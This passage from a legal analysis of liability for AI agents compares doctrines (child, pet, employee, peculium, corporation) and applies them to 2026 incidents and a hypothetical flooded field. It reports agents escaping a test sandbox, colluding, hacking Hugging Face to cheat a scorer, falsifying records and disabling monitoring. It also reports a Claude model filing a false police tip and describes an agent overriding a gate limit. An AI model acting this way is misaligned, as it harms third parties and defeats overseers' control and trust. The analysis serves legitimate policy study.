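The shop's agent is a Pomeranian, so the rival should sue the shop. This sorting helps identify a defendant, but it does not settle whether the shop is liable only if it was at fault. It also treats having an owner as a fact about the agent, although owners can sometimes choose to disappear. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) discusses OpenAI's agents under the heading of wolves, because they broke into another company's systems in July 2026 and surprised the people who made them. But OpenAI had trained those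 agents and was running them. The law does not excuse Scherer's farmer just because his wolf escaped, and losing control of an agent should not excuse its developer either.

**Employees.** An employer must pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. Lior would apply this rule to AI agents and make the person or company an agent works for pay. She calls the agent itself "judgment-proof", meaning that suing it would be pointless because it cannot pay. Under this rule, the shop would owe the rival all $200,000, because advertising was the agent's job.

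Some lawyers object that software cannot be an employee. Powell, in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, points out that only a person can be an agent in the legal sense. That is a fair account of the doctrine, but Lior borrows the rule for its reasons, and denies that using the word "agent" gives AI any human rights or duties. Those reasons apply to the shop, which profits from the advertising, decides what the agent may publish, and can buy insurance. Pearson's objection, that users cannot control an AI system as an employer controls a worker, is more serious. It applies well to someone chatting with a bot at home, but less well to a shop that could have made an employee approve each advertisement.

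The rule has an exception for independent contractors, who decide for themselves how to do a job. A customer usually does not pay for a contractor's wrongs. *Acting with AI* (2026) would apply the legal test for contractors, which depends on control, when a user and an agent plan a task together. A user who left most of the decisions to the agent could then avoid liability. The exception does little harm to the victims of human contractors, because a builder who drops a brick on someone can be sued and often has insurance. An agent cannot pay damages, so courts should hesitate before applying the exception to it.

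Roman law let the head of a household give an enslaved person a fund to manage, called a *peculium*. A son under his father's legal power could have one too, even as an adult. People who traded with the fund's manager could sue the head of the household, but usually only up to the fund's value. The legal scholar Ugo Pagallo discussed a digital version in *The Laws of Robots* (2013), in which an AI agent would have a fund to guarantee its dealings.

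If the shop had set aside $50,000 for its agent, the rival would collect that and lose the other $150,000. The advantage is that both sides know in advance how much money is available. But the shop would prefer a small fund, so legislators would have to set a minimum or require insurance.

The Roman rules also give less support to a cap than they seem to, because the limit applied only to debts from business dealings. For a wrong such as theft or damage to property, the head of the household had to pay in full or hand over the wrongdoer. A shop that handed over one copy of its AI agent would lose nothing. Even for business debts, the cap did not protect an owner who had approved the deal or had put the enslaved person in charge of a shop. A company that has an agent run its advertising looks much like the owner who put an enslaved person in charge of a shop.

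An enslaved Roman could understand right and wrong as well as his owner did. He lacked legal personhood because the law served his owner's interests, so we can't infer from his position what a being without mature judgment deserves. The comparison applies to AI agents only in how the law assigned financial liability for a slave's actions.

**Corporations.** Legislators could let each agent become something like a company, with its own assets and the ability to be sued. Scherer notes that shareholders normally don't pay a company's debts unless they have misbehaved, for example by knowingly giving it too little money to cover them. If the agent had $50,000, the rival would again lose most of its claim, unless a court found that the shop had deliberately underfunded the agent.

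Corporations are the best proof that a legal person doesn't need a mind. But according to an essay published by the Future of Life Institute, people can at least reassure themselves that humans are "pulling the levers" in a corporation. If an AI agent had its own company, the company would have limited liability and no human in control. State bans on AI personhood might not prevent this. Liebman notes that Idaho and Utah left corporate personhood unchanged, and cites Linda Halsey's argument that Idaho's ban conflicts with the personhood of companies run by AI systems.

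The table compares what the rival could claim. It uses the Dutch rules for children, because they shift liability most clearly as a child grows up, and treats the shop as the parent.

| Comparison | Who pays for the false story | Is the payer's fault needed? | Does liability shift as the agent improves? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | The shop, $200,000, while the agent counts as under 14. Later the agent, which has no money | No under 14, yes later | Yes, from the shop to the agent |
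| Pet | Nobody, because it is the first bite | The shop must have known of the danger | No, but a bad record makes the shop liable |
| Wild animal | The shop, $200,000 | No | No, unless courts reclassify the agent as a pet |
| Employee | The shop, $200,000 | No, but the agent's act must be wrongful | No, unless the agent counts as a contractor |
| Peculium, extended to wrongs | The shop, up to the $50,000 fund | No | No |
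| Corporation | The agent's own company, up to its $50,000 | Not the shop's, unless it underfunded the company | No, the shop has protection from the start |

Lior argues that the other comparisons all reduce to the relationship between an agent and the person it works for, because each one ends in a search for a human who can pay. That is broadly true, but the table shows that the comparisons differ on how much that human owes and whether carelessness matters. These differences determine whether the rival gets $200,000 or nothing.

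For an agent with a definite job, the employee comparison fits best. Under it, the business that chose the work pays for the harm, and the victim's compensation does not shrink as the agent becomes more capable. The comparison works less well for the developer's share. If the developer knew that its model invented stories about competitors, the shop should be able to recover some of the money from the developer, but an employer has no obvious claim against the people who raised a dishonest employee. Product liability would deal with the developer's share more directly. The Institute for Family Studies' *New IFS Policy Brief Explores the Debate Over AI and Personhood* favors starting with product liability, by treating AI as a tool. Pearson doubts that victims could often prove a defect in something so opaque.

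None of these comparisons works easily when nobody can find the owner. The state can appoint a guardian for a child who has no parents, but nobody has that duty toward an agent that keeps running after its owner has died. Leibo and colleagues suggest a solution from maritime law, in which a court can seize a ship and sell it to pay for the damage it caused, even if the owner is out of reach. They describe this as treating the ship as a person. Alexander and colleagues disagree, arguing that the court is only deciding what should happen to somebody's property. On their view, a court could seize an ownerless agent's money without calling the agent a person. Either way, the victim gets compensation only if the agent has money that a court can find.

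An agent's owner would be easier to identify before the agent does any harm. Weinstock suggests that a bank's website could refuse entry to any agent without the equivalent of a dog collar that identifies its owner.

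## How would these rules divide responsibility for a real incident?

California's AB 316 stops companies from blaming their AI's autonomy for harm. It covers developers, deployers and users, and took effect on January 1, 2026, as section 1714.46 of the Civil Code. OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in the state.

AB 316 stops defendants from arguing that the agent did it, but it creates no new duty. A victim still has to show that the defendant broke some other rule, such as the general duty of ordinary care, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee listed as existing law in *AB 316 (Krell)*. Defendants can still offer evidence about what caused the harm, whether they could have foreseen it, and how far other people were at fault. A company may therefore argue that nobody could have expected the agent to do what it did. For a mistake as strange as the pharmacy agent's,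 that argument is not much different from the one AB 316 bars.

American courts have also begun to decide when a company that supplies AI is responsible for decisions it makes for its customers. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty, applied for more than a hundred jobs with employers that used screening software from Workday, and all of them rejected him. He sued Workday for discrimination. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal judge in California let his claims go forward on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, because they had delegated the task of rejecting candidates to it. The ruling did not find Workday liable, and the agent in the judge's reasoning was Workday itself, not its software, so Hilbert overstates the ruling when he writes that the court held a company liable as the principal of its AI agent. The ruling also relies on discrimination statutes that cover an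 employer's agents, so it may not help someone whose loss has nothing to do with hiring.

Responsibility is clearer for deployers. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries. Google had argued that users could check the answers and knew not to trust AI blindly, but the court treated the summaries as an expression of Google's own business. Schneier, a security expert, thinks the law should treat every AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it. Otherwise a company could escape liability for bad medical or legal advice by replacing its doctors and lawyers with software.

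The European Union is about to make claims against manufacturers easier. Its revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. The directive counts software, including AI, as a product, and makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defects even if they were careful. A court can presume a defect that seems likely if the case is so technical that the victim would have excessive difficulty proving it. But only individuals can claim, and not for property they use solely for business. If an AI agent damages a company's computers, the company must rely on other national law.

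Reporting laws help officials learn of a danger even if nobody sues. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, developers of the most powerful models must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. From January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will allow large developers only 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). SB 53 defines these incidents narrowly, and most kinds involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

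Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for developers. Hilbert notes that the rule that employers are liable for their employees' actions fits a deployer and its agent well, but may not cover the company whose training gave the agent its tendencies. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, lists a developer's internal use of a model among the situations that product liability may not cover. A victim can still sue the developer for negligence, but the developer holds most of the evidence, and negligence law often doesn't compensate purely financial losses.

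Ramakrishnan proposes that courts change negligence law to deal with both problems. If a model did something closely resembling a serious human wrong, the victim could recover for economic or emotional harm, and the case could go to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. This would help victims less than the German presumption about parents, because the jury could still find for the developer even if it had proved nothing in its defense.

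### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking ability. It meant to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and broke into its servers. They were mainly looking for clues about how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could cheat.

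METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff to OpenAI for six days, along with a researcher from another organisation. They took no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of its models and could redact what they published. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

A court that treated the agents like children would begin with their capacity. METR found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, and joined anyway, partly to help their peers. If a twelve-year-old boy admitted this to the police, his admission might prove that he knew his act was seriously wrong. Such an admission is weaker evidence when it comes from a language model, as was the sales agent's written note of the rule against fake reviews. Agents also falsified parts of about 7 percent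 of the records that METR examined. But the cases METR saw were small tests of ways to fool the scorer, and the High Court of Australia did not accept RP's secrecy as proof that he understood his act was seriously wrong.

Readers of the report's online edition, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, pointed out that one agent declined to take part because it judged another agent's conduct malicious. Fischer and Ravizza might see this as a sign that such agents can act on a moral reason. However, more than 90 percent of the 533 agents already established on the message board quickly joined the attack, and a single refusal shows little about how the rest would respond if the harm were greater. This evidence falls well short of proof beyond reasonable doubt. Whether the agents can act on moral reasons matters little here, because OpenAI would be the defendant either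 way.

A teenager in the agents' position would have a good argument for mitigation. The trouble usually began with agents whose tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the test. Later arrivals found hundreds of peers already at work. Some agents recruited others and pressed them to run experiments for the good of the group, even though doing so would probably make them fail their own tasks. But this pressure does not reduce OpenAI's responsibility, because OpenAI chose the test, ran the agents side by side and gave them a shared tool through which they could notice one another. OpenAI has a better claim to credit for letting outsiders read more than a thousand records of what its agents did and thought.

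The standard of care for this work should be high. Like the motorboat in Minnesota, an agent that can break into computers endangers people who cannot see it coming, so OpenAI could not excuse itself by saying the models were experimental. It had also switched off safeguards that its public models have. Hilbert describes this as a way to measure the agents' raw ability, which is a legitimate purpose because a filter that blocks hacking would hide that ability. But testing without those safeguards required OpenAI to isolate the agents more strictly from other people's systems.

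California argues that OpenAI failed to do this. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on November 16, the state's Department of Justice calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI has replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified.

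OpenAI trained the agents, set their permissions and gave them their tasks, so all of Hilbert's layers trace back to OpenAI. AB 316 would still let the company argue that others were also at fault, such as whoever exposed the Hugging Face login details that the agents found online. A jury might reduce OpenAI's share of responsibility a little for that, but the login details would have been harmless if the agents had stayed where OpenAI meant to keep them.

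The most damaging allegations concern notice and come from a separate suit by Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes the suit in detail. LASST alleges that agents had reached the internet by May 26 and taken control of a shared internal tool by June 26. OpenAI took the tool offline on July 5 and resumed testing on July 7. The agents soon built a new message board, and the attack on Hugging Face followed within days. If OpenAI knew why the tool had to come down, it acted like a father who takes a lighter from his son and gives it back two days later.

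If OpenAI did not know, a court would ask whether it should have known. California alleges that the company ignored or missed signs for weeks, and OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. No court has yet tested these allegations, and METR's inquiry did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. OpenAI calls LASST's suit "completely without merit". It could argue that misuse of an internal tool gave little warning of an attack on another company, just as the pocket knife in the Georgia case did not give enough warning of the butcher knife. But if its agents had already reached the internet, an attack on someone outside the company was an obvious next danger.

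So far, most of the correction has come from OpenAI. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals. In October the company disclosed that agents working inside it had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. This could mean the repairs were incomplete, or that OpenAI had become better at finding such faults.

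LASST wants a court to forbid OpenAI from knowingly entering other people's computers without authorisation, directly or through agents. Such an order would usefully specify the behaviour that has to change. But it would do little to prevent an attack that takes the company by surprise, because OpenAI would not be acting knowingly.

The same word makes LASST's case harder to prove, because the California hacking statute it relies on also requires knowledge. AB 316 does not help, because it bars an excuse but does not show that OpenAI knew what its agents were doing. LASST can cite agents that described the attack as unethical in their reasoning, but a court would have to treat what the agents "knew" as OpenAI's knowledge. Prosecutors who rely on innocent agency have a similar difficulty when nobody behind the agent intended a crime.

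California's suit avoids this problem by relying on unfair competition and public nuisance. The state wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits from them. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that the state also seeks the return of money people lost and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The total penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. According to the state, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Eighty violations would cost each defendant $200,000, about half the value of the computing that METR used to investigate. If the court counted every misleading statement to every customer, the total could be far higher.

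SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report the attack. Nobody is known to have been hurt, and the agents that falsified records were trying to deceive a scorer, not the company's staff. OpenAI could also dispute that the attack showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. State officials have used other powers to get information. Fifteen states demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, and California served a subpoena in September. The state complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages.

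### A false tip in Philadelphia

In the same month, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic reviewed similar cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites. In most of them, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

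The tip is poor evidence of capacity because it does not show that the agent understood that real detectives might read it and waste days on it. An agent in a test may treat a live website as part of the exercise, as a child playing detective might call a real police station. If that happened here, it would be a reason to blame the agent less, but it would not excuse Anthropic, which decided whether its agents could reach live websites.

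The Minnesota court's concern about hidden immaturity applies here, since police reading an online tip cannot see who sent it. But police expect some false tips, and one more false tip is much less dangerous than a motorboat or a hacking agent. Reasonable care might require only that Anthropic stop agents from submitting forms to real websites without a person's approval.

Anthropic was both developer and deployer, so it alone could supervise the agent. Whether it had notice is less clear than in OpenAI's case. By late July, Anthropic had reported that agents had escaped from test environments to cheat on tasks, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Those escapes were a reason to watch its agents closely but gave little warning that one would lie to the police.

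The delay after the tip is harder to excuse. A parent who was at work cannot go back and see what a child did that afternoon, but a company that keeps records of its agents' actions can search them for forms sent to government websites. Two months looks too long, even though the delay seems to have done little damage. If the tip had accused a real person and the police had acted on it, each week of silence could have added to the harm, as each new visitor to the fake Facebook profile did in the Athearns' case.

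Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This is incapacitation, which works on every model at once, even if nobody knows why one of them misbehaved. But tests without live access may be less realistic, so Anthropic will have a reason to restore it eventually.

SB 53 probably did not require Anthropic to report the tip, because it injured nobody and had little to do with catastrophe. Even if the law had covered it, the 15 days would have started only when Anthropic discovered the incident, so a company that does not look for incidents would have no deadline. Georgia's rule for parents is better in this respect, because it also covers what they should have known. Legislators could start the 15 days when a reasonably careful developer would have discovered the incident.

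The table compares how the parental rules would apply if Hugging Face or the police sued for their losses.

| Rule | Hugging Face attack | Philadelphia tip |
|---|---|---|
| Negligent supervision | OpenAI pays if it knew, or should have known, that its agents were escaping | Anthropic probably owes nothing, unless earlier incidents were warning enough |
| Presumed fault | OpenAI pays unless it proves that it supervised properly or that the attack would have happened anyway | Anthropic pays unless it proves the same about the tip |
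| Strict liability | OpenAI pays, perhaps less if Hugging Face was partly at fault | Anthropic pays, but the loss is very small |
| Current American law | Hugging Face could sue for negligence, but had not sued by early October. California seeks penalties and court orders | The police would have to prove carelessness and a loss that the law compensates |

If LASST's dates are right, OpenAI would probably have to pay under all three parental rules. The choice of rule matters more for the tip, because the warning was weaker. Anthropic would probably win under negligent supervision but might lose under presumed fault, since it would have to explain why an agent under its control could send false information to the police.

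Stricter rules could also make companies less open. Ramakrishnan warns that fear of liability may discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. LASST drew much of its complaint from OpenAI's technical report and METR's investigation, so other companies may hesitate to publish as much. METR admits that this concern affected some of its decisions about what to write. Ramakrishnan therefore wants regulators or independent experts to check developers' work in advance, so that the public depends less on what companies choose to disclose.

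### One flooded field and three defendants

OpenAI and Anthropic were each both the developer and the deployer, so there was little responsibility to divide. Many agents have a separate developer, deployer and user. For example, a farmer might tell an AI agent to water a dry field by Friday. An irrigation company runs the agent and has given it control of the gates on a shared canal, with a software limit on how far each gate may open. The gate to the farmer's field is stuck, so the agent overrides the limit on another gate and floods a neighbour's strawberries, causing $100,000 of damage.

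The developer's tests had shown that its model overrode limits in one of every fifty tasks when it got stuck. The developer told the irrigation company, which could have fitted a cheap mechanical stop to each gate but did not. The farmer knew nothing about this and had only asked for water.

Under AB 316, each of the three could still point to the others' mistakes. The table shows how a California jury might plausibly divide the loss under negligence law and how changing one fact would alter the result. No statute sets these shares, and another jury could choose different ones.

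| What changes | Developer | Irrigation company | Farmer | Neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $25,000 | $75,000 | $0 | $0 |
| The developer hid its test results | $75,000 | $25,000 | $0 | $0 |
| The farmer had seen the agent override a limit last month and told nobody | $20,000 | $50,000 | $30,000 | $0 |
| The developer is bankrupt | $0 | $100,000 | $0 | $0 |
| The company had fitted sound mechanical stops, and one broke without warning | $25,000 | $0 | $0 | $75,000 |
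| The stops were sound, and the developer's thorough tests had found no problem | $0 | $0 | $0 | $100,000 |

In the original case, the irrigation company pays the most because it had a specific warning and a cheap way to prevent the flood. The developer also owes something for releasing a model it knew would sometimes override limits. If the developer hid the test results, much of the blame shifts to it, but the company still owes a share because it should not have relied on software alone to control a gate that could flood a neighbour.

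The farmer becomes liable only after seeing the agent misbehave. He then has a reason to act, as the Athearns did after the school's form arrived, although he controls less than the irrigation company does. If the developer is bankrupt, its share of the blame stays the same, but the irrigation company has to pay the developer's share of the victim's economic loss, because California makes each negligent defendant liable for all of that loss.

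The fifth row is the least certain. If only one defendant was careless, a court would normally make it pay for all the damage it caused. The developer would therefore owe $100,000, unless the jury decided that the broken stop was a separate cause of most of the flooding.

In the last row nobody was careless, so the neighbour bears the whole loss. Presumed fault would change this only if the developer or the irrigation company could not prove it had been careful, perhaps because it had kept no records. Under the rule for employees, the irrigation company would pay $100,000 if a human operator would have been negligent in making the same override. The EU's new directive could make the developer pay for damage caused by a defect without proof of carelessness. It would not cover strawberries that the neighbour grew only to sell, but a family could claim for a vegetable garden ruined by the same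 water.
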